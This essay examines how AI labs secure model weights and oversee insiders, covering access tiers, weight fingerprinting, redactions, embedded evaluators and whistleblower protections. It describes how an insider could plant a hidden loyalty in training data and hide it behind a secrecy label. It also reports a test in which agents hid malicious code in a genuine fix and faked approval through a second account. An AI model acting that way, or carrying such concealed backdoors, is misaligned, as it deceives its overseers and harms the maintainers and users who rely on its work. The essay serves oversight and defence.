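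A lab can't recall a model's weights after they leak, although it can change a leaked prompt or password. RAND counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had meant to share its model only with approved researchers, but somebody posted it online about a week after the announcement.

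A lab can't redact weights before showing them to staff, as it can a spec, because nobody can identify the dangerous part. At the illustrative leak rate used earlier, 0.05% per person per year, each extra person with access to weights whose theft would cost $5 billion adds $2.5 million a year in expected harm. The extra access would barely improve detection.

None of this applies to a model whose weights the lab has already published. RAND excludes these models because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. An old, unpublished model that rivals have long overtaken needs some protection, but less than a current one.

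Size is the one feature of weights that helps the lab protect them, because a large file takes time to copy. Copying a 2-terabyte file out of the lab's network takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second it takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

### How few people need a copy

Much of the current thinking about weight security comes from RAND's report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Some need only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The report also set out the five security levels that RAND later adapted for algorithmic insights.

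Level 2 doesn't cover threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. For Level 3, which does cover them, RAND stresses reducing the number of people with authorized access to the weights and having those who keep access work through software that makes copying difficult. Most jobs don't require a copy of the weights. For example, an engineer who wants to see how a model answers 10,000 test questions only needs to be able to run it.

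The experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that better software would ease the conflict, which seems right. If 300 researchers can run their experiments through a tool that doesn't give them the file, the lab can limit direct access to 20 people without slowing most of the others.

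They also argued about whether to cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A cap works well for a research cluster that sends out a few charts a day. But a chatbot that sends a billion 4-kilobyte answers a day sends out 4 terabytes, and a cap that allows this would also let a thief take the weights, if the thief could disguise them as answers.

### Anthropic's controls

Other labs have made similar promises in general terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every developer policy it examined includes a commitment to protect the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. Anthropic has described its methods in more detail. On the page where it records changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) still displays the plans it announced in October 2024. For an engineer who wants to work on a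 model, they amount to this:

1. The engineer uses a research tool that doesn't give direct access to the weights.
2. If the task requires direct access, the engineer asks for it, gives a reason and confirms the request with a hardware security key.
3. Another employee approves or refuses.
4. The engineer gets the smallest set of permissions that will do, and only temporarily.
5. People and software monitor how the engineer uses the access.

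The company also planned to leave fake weights on its systems as bait, since nobody with an honest purpose would open them.

Much of this was in place by February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten controls, including approval by a second employee, limits on outgoing data, and hourly logins for people with privileged cloud accounts. Only approved company devices can connect to systems that contain weights, and those systems reject sensitive commands from outside approved network locations, even if the sender has a valid password. Anthropic listed ten controls again in August, but according to rud.is, it redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strong the controls are.

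Requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights does little to stop a chief executive whose own assistant can give the approval. The rule is stronger if the approver works in another department and has a job that doesn't depend on the person asking. Staff could also see a monthly count of approved requests, with the department and broad purpose of each, which would tell a thief almost nothing useful.

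### The insiders outside the standard

Anthropic calls the protections for its more dangerous models ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Until May 14, 2025, the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that date, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered insiders who were sophisticated or worked for a state.

Anthropic gave no reason in its short notice of the change, but it did in its risk report of February 2026, where it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states requires more security investment than it has achieved so far. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, in the same month as the amendment, so it looks as though the company narrowed its promise to what it could deliver. That is still better than leaving in place a promise it couldn't meet.

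The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Critics have also asked how many people at the cloud companies that run Claude fit this definition. That depends on whether access to the machines is enough or whether the person must also have permission to use the weights.

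The people Anthropic excludes still need a colleague's approval, and software still monitors them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that these controls would stop them. They have the best chance of stealing or altering a model, and they could easily include an executive who wants the model to serve private ends. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so the ASL-3 standard falls short of it on this point.

Anthropic accepts that this won't be good enough for long. In the July 2026 version of its policy, it recommends that once AI can automate research, the whole industry should have security at roughly RAND's level 4 and controls that can restrain every insider "up to and including the company's CEO". But it says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. According to rud.is, the August risk report says that no leading developer, including Anthropic, yet meets the standard for stopping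 sophisticated insiders and the best-equipped states.

The same report gives reasons to expect that protecting weights will get harder. Labs keep adding data centers with uneven security, attackers benefit from better AI, and theft becomes more attractive each time a lab closes a legitimate route to a model. For example, a criminal who can no longer buy access under a false name has more reason to steal the weights. Anthropic has since built prototypes of highly isolated research systems, and in October it said it planned to run models in isolated environments soon, though in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two.

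### Using a model without holding it

When a person has only query access to a model, the lab still controls the machine it runs on, so it can record the questions, screen the answers, limit usage and cut the person off. The lab loses these controls once somebody has a copy of the weights.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the software that normally blocks dangerous biology. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the problem, which it couldn't have done if they had taken the weights. But it learned of the problem from an outside tip, so being able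 to cut off access doesn't guarantee that a lab will notice misuse.

Query access can also let someone copy part of a model. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, and RAND includes this among its 38 methods of theft. rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the copying model at high-risk tasks. A staff of 4,000 would exceed that number with three conversations each, so a lab can't detect distillation from the company-wide total. It should look instead for a single account that collects thousands of long transcripts.

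With that precaution, all staff can safely query most of the models that their leaders use. Anthropic says it deploys its leading models inside the company before releasing them, so this is already fairly normal. Staff should get the same version as executives, and the lab should tell them if an executive's version differs.

Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that employees won't find a narrow secret loyalty just by asking the model questions. But letting thousands of employees query the model also removes much of the advantage a few people would gain from exclusive access to very capable AI. Forethought warns that such a group could use the AI to plan strategy, attack computer systems or hide loyalties that nobody else can detect.

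### A fingerprint for the file

Altering the weights may do more damage than stealing them. Anthropic (2026) lists both as critical safety incidents in a June policy proposal. A lab can use the kind of digital fingerprint that Forethought recommends to let all staff help check for alterations without showing anyone the weights file.

The usual tool for detecting changes to a model's weights is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. In a toy version, a model has four weights, 12, 7, 30 and 5. Multiplying each weight by its position and adding the results gives 12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136. Dividing 136 by 97 leaves a remainder of 39, which is the model's fingerprint. If someone changes the 7 to an 8, the sum becomes 138 and the fingerprint becomes 41.

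Suppose this change makes the model favor the chief executive. The table compares an executive who makes the change after training with one who introduces it during training.

| | Change made after training | Change made during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1: training ends and the lab records the fingerprint | 12, 7, 30, 5 gives 39 | 12, 8, 30, 5 gives 41 |
| March 10: the lab checks the file before release | 12, 8, 30, 5 gives 41 | 12, 8, 30, 5 gives 41 |
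| Result | The fingerprints differ, so someone changed the file | The fingerprints match, and the loyalty goes unnoticed |

The lab ends up with the same disloyal model both times, but the fingerprint exposes only the change made after March 1.

The toy calculation would be useless in practice because it is easy to cheat. Someone could raise the first weight by 2 and lower the second by 1, and the fingerprint would still be 39. With a proper hash such as SHA-256, changing a single weight alters about half of the bits in the fingerprint, and nobody knows a workable way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. The 64-character fingerprint doesn't help anyone reconstruct the model, so a lab can safely show it to every employee.

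Most employees can't calculate the fingerprint, since that requires access to the file. Two people from different departments, or an outside auditor, could calculate it independently and publish the result inside the company. Labs also change files for ordinary reasons, such as rounding the weights so that the model costs less to run. Each new file needs its own fingerprint, with a note of which file it came from, who made the change and why. Without those notes, staff would see frequent unexplained changes and stop paying attention.

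A matching file doesn't prove that the lab is using it. An executive could leave the approved weights in storage and secretly use a different set to answer certain users. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a running model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company also began to sign all text that passes between its internal systems so that it can detect any alteration. Signing has already exposed one very rare glitch, which turned out to be harmless. If the prototype works at full scale, staff could compare the fingerprints of the model that the lab tested, the model it approved and the model that answers them.

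### Tests by a cleared team

Specialists can learn things from a model's weights that ordinary readers can't. As a model works through a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called internal representations. Researchers can look in these for patterns associated with a particular idea, such as deception or a named person. A team could, for example, give the model 1,000 business questions, half of them about a company that the chief executive secretly owns, and check whether that half produces a pattern normally associated with protecting somebody's interests.

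In the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, the three teams that found the model's hidden goal had access to the weights as well as the data. Anthropic says that all its recent system cards include evidence from this kind of research. The methods are still far from reliable, and a pattern that looks like favoritism may only mean that the model recognizes a name.

Perhaps ten people could examine the weights for the lab, and everyone else could read their results. A useful summary would include what the team looked for, how often it found loyalties that colleagues had planted as a test, and the fingerprint of the model it examined, since a clean result for one set of weights doesn't show that another is clean. An executive shouldn't choose the team. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get, and some of the ten could be those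 evaluators.

### Models without refusal training

For most models, a lab can restrict access to the weights and still let all staff query the model. Helpful-only models, which don't refuse requests, are an exception because their answers can be dangerous too. Labs have good reason to keep such models, since a researcher testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon learns little if it refuses to answer. But if all 4,000 employees could query a helpful-only model, each of them would have expert help with tasks that the lab's public products refuse to do.

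Honest users can cause harm as well. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested several models with their usual safeguards off and deliberately gave them internet access. According to rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times, and the models acted against real targets in ten of those runs. One agent hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to an open-source program and used a second account to fake approval for it. Internet access made the test riskier than using the models in a chat window, but nobody had stolen weights or intended an attack. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

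The lab should therefore restrict use of these models, but it doesn't have to hide that they exist. Anthropic's February risk report has a section on a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. It also describes Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests related to national security. Claude Gov's users need at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic says it doesn't currently monitor how they use the model. In August the company revealed a stronger model it called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release the model. If a lab can tell the public this much, it has little reason to keep the same information from its own lawyers and engineers.

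Employees need more detail than the public, though. The February report puts models that Anthropic uses only internally into one broad category, which covers producing training data, scoring answers and research. Staff could see an entry for each model, like those suggested earlier for executives' AI tools, with the date when the approval expires. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially riskier model internally. The entry could link to a version of that report.

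The list of users is the most useful part for oversight. If a helpful-only model has 15 users, 14 on the safety testing team and one in the chief executive's office, staff can see which user to ask about. The list would also help a spy decide whom to bribe or threaten, and RAND lists both bribery and threats as methods of theft. A lab could give job titles instead of names for junior staff, but it should always name executives, because they are the users most likely to misuse the model to gain power and colleagues can usually identify them by title anyway.

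Forethought recommends securing models without guardrails even against senior executives. So an executive shouldn't be able to approve their own access, give a friend access or delete the record of what they asked. An independent reviewer could read the questions, and staff could see how many each user had sent.

The list of approved models would still miss a model that nobody registered. Anyone with permission to fine-tune a lab's weights could train away an ordinary model's refusals over a weekend and never mention it. The computing cluster's records would show when the job started, which weights it loaded and which account ran it. A lab could have software compare every fine-tuning job with the list and send any job without a match to someone outside the training team on the next working day.

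## How access tiers are drawn and policed inside labs

Suppose a lab decides that all staff may read its system prompts, a small team may search its training data, and hardly anyone may copy its weights. The lab then has to assign every document and every person to a tier, which is a class of information together with the group allowed to see it. Someone has to make these assignments, and someone else should be able to overrule them.

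Labs rarely publish their rules on which staff can see what. The fullest public example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and whose access rules cover only risk reports. Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months to describe what its models could do, how the company guards against catastrophic harm, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy gives employees no right to see prompts, training examples or grading rules. But risk reports mix safety evidence with trade secrets, as training data do, so the way Anthropic divides them up is useful for the harder cases.

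### Who reads Anthropic's risk reports

In the table below, "regular-clearance staff" is Anthropic's term for employees with ordinary internal access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

| Readers | What they get |
| --- | --- |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, with the feedback that staff gave on it |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic holds a full external review | Everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons |
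| At least 200 employees | The unredacted report |
| All regular-clearance staff | A minimally redacted report |
| The public | A redacted report |

Anthropic gives four grounds for redaction, and says there may be others: obeying the law or a contract, protecting intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from people who could exploit it, and protecting individuals' privacy. Intellectual property is the widest ground, since it covers training methods, technical details of models and "other confidential business information". An executive who wanted to hide a loyalty planted in a model would probably cite this ground.

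Until July, everyone with regular clearance got the unredacted report. Anthropic says it changed this because the company keeps growing and because some information may matter to the risk assessment but be so sensitive that fewer employees should see it.

Growth is a fair reason, as the earlier arithmetic on readers suggests. But under the old rule nobody could choose the readers. The new rule requires at least 200 readers without specifying who picks them or from which departments, so an executive could leave out the people most likely to object. The minimum also doesn't rise with the size of the company, so 200 people would be 5% of the staff at a lab of 4,000 but 2% at a lab of 10,000.

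A lab could keep the smaller group of 200 and still limit handpicking by drawing half of it at random from staff who pass the same security checks. A leader could fill the other half with friends but would have to expect that 100 people the leader hadn't picked would read the same pages.

Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each. It makes no such promise about the version for regular-clearance staff. An employee could partly work out what is missing by comparing the two versions, since anything hidden from staff is presumably also hidden from the public. Marking the redactions in the staff version would be simpler and would have no downside for Anthropic.

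The 200 readers can help check the redactions. Anthropic must hold an external review if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge the company's conclusions. The company says employees with the full text can speak up if they think the redactions go that far. They would need to persuade only one of four parties: the chief executive, the board, the Trust, or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

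Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must also receive it. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves each risk report together with the officer. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised reporting procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could be useful because someone who finds an odd redaction will seldom know whether it breaks a rule.

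The August 2026 report shows why the missing passages could matter. According to its table of contents, Anthropic argues in one section that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. This is probably the section most relevant to secret loyalties. An engineer who had noticed a strange training run could compare it with that argument only if their copy included the relevant paragraphs.

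Anthropic has said less about how it controls access to everything else. In October 2024, it planned to use several clearance levels, data labels, and separate permissions for each role to control access to training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before a training run. It also planned to divide material by type so that one stolen account would expose only part of it. Anthropic called the plans non-binding and didn't specify in them which files staff at each clearance level could open.

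### Clearance by project at OpenAI

OpenAI has limited some access by project. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* summarizes a July 2025 Financial Times report on "information tenting", in which employees can access only the projects they have specific clearance for. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and installed biometric locks.

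The company described these measures as part of a broader investment in security rather than a response to any incident. The measures followed accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built models by distilling OpenAI's. Tents can't prevent distillation, which requires only query access. They are much better at stopping an employee from taking an unreleased technique to another company, which is also the purpose of the compartments RAND recommends.

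Under a clearance system based on rank, a new employee with regular clearance can read whatever that level allows. Tenting instead grants access one project at a time, and the people who run a project have a large say in who joins it. If they are doing something improper, nobody outside the project can see it. A lab that uses tenting can still leave some information open to everyone. OpenAI, for example, lets all its staff comment on the Model Spec.

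A lab with tents could show all employees a list of them, with each project's code name, owner, opening date and number of members. A tent with 60 researchers would look normal, but employees might ask about one with four members, permission to change training data and an owner in the chief executive's office. The lab could also place one person in every tent who doesn't report to the project's owner, preferably someone who can understand the work.

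OpenAI also reportedly looks for leakers after information gets out. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays an account by The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. When a news article describes the company's internal affairs, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The tool looks for files or channels containing the same information, then lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

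Security teams can quickly narrow the search for a leaker by comparing access lists. Suppose an article contains one fact from a document that 300 people could open and another from a channel with 80 members. If only six people had access to both, the security team has six suspects. The method works equally well against a spy and against an employee who told a journalist about a loyalty planted in a model.

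Whistleblowers are harder to identify when more people have access, which gives a lab another reason to show harmless material to everyone. If all 4,000 employees can read a system prompt, an access list won't reveal who complained about it. If only 20 can, a whistleblower takes a serious personal risk and the other 19 may come under suspicion too, so small tiers tend to discourage their members from speaking up.

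A tool that reads messages can also discourage people from checking a suspicion with a colleague first. Someone who asks on Slack whether a training file looks odd has created a record that the security team can search. A lab should block the tool from reading its reporting channels and require a second department to approve each search. It could also show all staff how many searches the security team ran each month.

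### Google's shared code

Google has long taken the opposite approach. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016), by Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg, describes a shared store of about two billion lines of code in which all full-time engineers could read more than 99% of the files. Google restricted the rest, such as important configuration files and business-critical algorithms, and logged who read and changed each file. If someone added a secret by mistake, administrators could delete it and check who had already opened it.

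An engineer at Google could read a file unless someone had restricted it, while an OpenAI employee under tenting needed permission to read anything about a project. The difference matters most for files that nobody has thought about, which stayed open at Google but would stay closed under tenting.

Google's employees used this openness to check on their leaders. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China. Only a few hundred of the company's about 88,000 employees had known about it. A source told The Intercept that Google then cut off access to documents about the project and restored it one document at a time.

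Google later moved engineers to other work, but some employees doubted that the project had ended and monitored changes to its code. In March 2019 The Intercept reported that these employees had counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 over the next two months. Google replied that nobody was working on such a project and that it had no plans to launch one. The changes may have been routine cleanup, so the count doesn't show that Google was lying. But read-only access to the code had let employees test a statement by their own management without asking permission.

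Google became stricter about internal documents. In November 2019 it fired four employees who had been active in workplace protests, saying they had systematically opened and shared other people's work in breach of its data security rules. The four said Google had recently rewritten those rules so that just looking at certain documents could get someone fired. US labor officials later filed a complaint against the company over some of that year's firings.

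Whatever the four did, a rule against opening documents that the system lets you open is a bad way to draw an access tier. Employees can't tell in advance which files they could be fired for opening, and a manager who wants to get rid of a critic can search the logs for a violation. If a lab doesn't want someone to read a file, it should lock the file. It can still punish employees for copying files in bulk or sending them outside the company, since employees know when they are doing either.

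### What employees learn by working there

*How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, tries to quantify how much an ordinary employee under these restrictions knows about a lab that an outsider doesn't. Buck estimated that being able to see about 2.5 months into the future would be as helpful for AI safety as a job at a leading AI company. Lab employees whom Buck consulted typically gave a similar figure.

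Buck talks to lab researchers all the time and hears much of what they are allowed to share, so the gap would be wider for most people. The estimate also leaves out some benefits of working at a lab, such as using the newest models. Buck and Anders would like someone to do a proper survey.

One guess is that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Compartments restrict access to the rest. A salesperson presumably closes much less of the gap, even with the same formal clearance, because people learn many things from their work and from whoever sits nearby.

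According to Buck and Anders, insiders' most important advantage is knowing how a company trains its models to behave well, which problems come up and how it deals with them. They note that labs have published especially little about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. They rank early knowledge of what new models can do second and secret algorithms last, partly because openly available models aren't far behind closed ones and people can already learn much about how training works from them.

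This ranking is encouraging for a lab that wants to share more, because the methods that shape behavior are the most useful for understanding safety and the algorithms a rival would most like to copy are the least useful. The two overlap in the training code, as the earlier example of scoring rules showed, but a lab can often separate them. But Buck was asking what would help a safety researcher. Someone looking for a dishonest executive would care more about who changed a reward and when.

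Buck and Anders expect insiders' advantage to shrink for now, because competition forces labs to release models quickly. It could grow again if one company pulled ahead and felt less pressure to release anything. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months when it had such a lead. If AI were speeding up research at the leading company, the company might delay releases, and its staff might stop gossiping with outsiders. A lab that waits until then to decide what its employees may see will be deciding when it has the most to hide.

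### Hiding misconduct behind a label

In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia and killed nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued, but the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report because the plane had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. In 2000 a daughter of one of the engineers obtained a copy and found that it described maintenance failures and revealed very little about the equipment. A federal appeals court later declined to call the government's claim a fraud, because officials might honestly have feared what the report would reveal about the plane.

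Anyone who can label a document secret can use the label to hide mistakes, as the widows' families suspected the Air Force of doing. Honest officials also restrict too much, because they may get into trouble for a leak but rarely for an unnecessary label. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been classified.

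An executive at an AI lab could have examples planted in a model's training data to favor a company the executive owns, then label the record of that batch "proprietary training method" so that only three people can open it. Several safeguards could make this kind of concealment harder.

| Safeguard | What it would do | How the executive might respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announce that the restriction exists | Staff see that someone restricted a training record on March 3 | Restrict 50 harmless records on the same day |
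| Let an outsider judge it | A reviewer opens the record and finds no valuable method | Keep the record outside the reviewer's agreed scope |
| Make labels expire | The record opens after six months unless someone renews the label and gives a reason | Renew it |
| Let employees challenge it | An engineer who remembers the batch asks a panel to open the record | Make sure that no engineer saw the batch |
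| Ban secrecy that conceals wrongdoing | The label becomes an offense in itself | Rely on nobody finding out |

The announcement takes the least effort of these, and some of the others depend on it, because an employee can't challenge a label without knowing that it exists. But a reader learns only that something is missing, and may badly misjudge how much it matters.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report differed. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator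 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence was probably true, but many readers would have assumed the number was well below two, even if they saw a notice that Anthropic had redacted something nearby. Only someone who had seen both versions could point out the difference.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic already has outsiders read material that most of its staff can't see. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received some unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under fairly weak terms. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped them from publishing it. It did neither, and they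 made only minor changes in response to its comments.

The terms for outside evaluators have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to know nearly as much as the company does and to tell the public what they conclude.

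EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic used that power within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and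 couldn't discuss.

The number of redactions in a review is a poor measure of how open a lab is, because a reviewer who sees very little gives the company little to redact. Anthropic redacted nothing from the earlier review, which it could have blocked completely, but those reviewers had read only a single report. The later team had seen extensive private data, and Anthropic redacted a great deal from its review even though the company had given up its veto.

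Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since evidence about how fast a lab is improving its models could easily show a rival how to do the same. But an executive with something to hide would give the same reason. The arrangement is still much better than ordinary secrecy, because METR has read the redacted parts and can disagree in public. METR did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

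Anthropic's policy goes further for the full external reviews it promises in some cases, and requires the reviewer to assess the redactions. The reviewer has to judge whether the stated reasons are sound, whether Anthropic has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted text bears on any disagreement. The Trust has to approve the reviewer, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic can withhold text from the reviewer for legal reasons, but not just because the text is sensitive or might leak. A lab could apply the same test to what it hides from its staff and tell them the result.

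In November 2026 OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay of a few weeks does little harm to a study of how models reason, but it could do a lot of harm if an assessor had found someone tampering with a model already in use. Assessors should be able to tell the board about such a finding at once.

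The evaluators have so far focused mainly on catastrophic risk, such as models that sabotage research or help build weapons. A training batch flattering to an executive's other company could easily fall outside their remit, and six people can't read everything in a large company. They would be more likely to find the batch if an employee told them where to look.

The agreements are also largely voluntary, so a lab could decline to renew them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making embedded evaluators one of the principles of a US law on advanced AI. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he is one of the people such evaluators would check. If the law also specified which redactions a company may demand, a lab with something to hide couldn't simply negotiate weaker terms.

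### Borrowing from the rules on state secrets

Governments have had longer than AI labs to think about dishonest labels. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 to regulate classified information, contains versions of the last three safeguards in the table.

An official who classifies something has to set a date or event after which it stops being secret. If the official can't name an earlier date, the limit is normally ten years, with extensions to 25 for more sensitive material. Some techniques at AI labs lose their value within months, so six months would be a better default there than ten years.

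Suppose a lab restricts 100 documents a week. If the labels never expire, it will have 26,000 restricted documents after five years. If each label lapses after six months and owners renew one in ten, the total levels off at about 2,900. The lab would handle about 11 renewals a week, few enough for an independent reviewer to read each document and ask why it still has to be secret. The executive in the example could renew the label on the planted batch, but would have to explain the renewal twice a year to someone who had read the documents.

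Under the order, people with access to classified information are also expected to challenge labels they believe are improper. Agencies must protect them from retribution and provide an impartial reviewer, whose decision they can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. But only people who already have access have this right, and they may have chosen the label themselves or worked with it for years. A lab should let any employee challenge a restriction, even without seeing the document. A panel could read it and tell the employee only that the label was justified or had been removed.

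Some employees would waste the panel's time. If 4,000 people each filed one challenge a year, the panel would get about 80 a week, most of them probably about the same few documents. The panel could answer those together and publish the answers internally.

Finally, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. A lab that adopted the clause on embarrassment couldn't have restricted something like Meta's chatbot standards merely because readers would be appalled. The ban won't stop a determined wrongdoer from labeling a document to hide a crime, since nobody will admit that reason on a form. It is more useful afterward, when an employee who exposes the document can point to the rule, and a board can punish the executive for the label without having to prove what the hidden training data did.

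When Kean concluded that secrecy was excessive, an earlier order with many of the same rules was already in force, so writing the rules down is not enough. A lab has an easier task than a government because it has fewer documents and one board above everyone, but the board has to want to know whether the rules are followed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

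The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the communications about their dismissal had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes briefing an evaluator might still send the evaluator something the policy forbids, and a company might enforce a real rule more eagerly against people it finds troublesome.

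Whichever account is correct, other employees who don't know what the three did wrong will avoid anything that might be similar, and may not tell an evaluator about a suspicious training run. In the earlier example, 200 readers who each had a 1% chance of speaking up gave an 87% chance of detection. If fear of dismissal cut each reader's chance to 0.3%, the chance of detection would fall to 45%, even though all 200 could still read the same documents.

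A lab can reduce this fear without giving up the power to punish real leaks. It could write down what employees may tell each embedded evaluator, preferably as a short list of exceptions to a general permission. An employee who was unsure could ask a named person, get a written answer within a day, and be safe from punishment for following it. OpenAI needs such a list more urgently since its agreement with METR, announced about five weeks after the dismissals, because more of its staff will now have reason to talk to METR.

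After dismissing someone over sensitive information, the lab could also have a person outside management review the case and tell staff which rule the employee broke. Privacy or a lawsuit may prevent a full account, but even one sentence, such as "sent unreleased test results to a personal email address", would show most people that they need not fear an ordinary conversation with an evaluator.

### What an employee may tell an official

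An employee whose company won't listen can rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which gives immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for confidentially reporting suspected lawbreaking to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official. The immunity also covers disclosing the secret in a court filing made under seal, and it applies to contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who wasn't told.

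An engineer who found the planted training batch could therefore describe it to a regulator, including any valuable technique in the record, without losing a trade-secret case. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into a restricted file, so it offers less help to people outside the tier, who may suspect something but have no lawful way to get the evidence.

The conduct also has to look illegal. Training a model to deceive its customers may well be fraud, but it is less clear which law an executive breaks by making a model speak favorably of their political allies. Disclosure rules help because a company that hides such conduct may then be making a false statement. Buck and Anders mention a California law, SB 53, under which companies report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. An employee who knew such a report was false would have grounds to suspect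 a violation and an official to tell.

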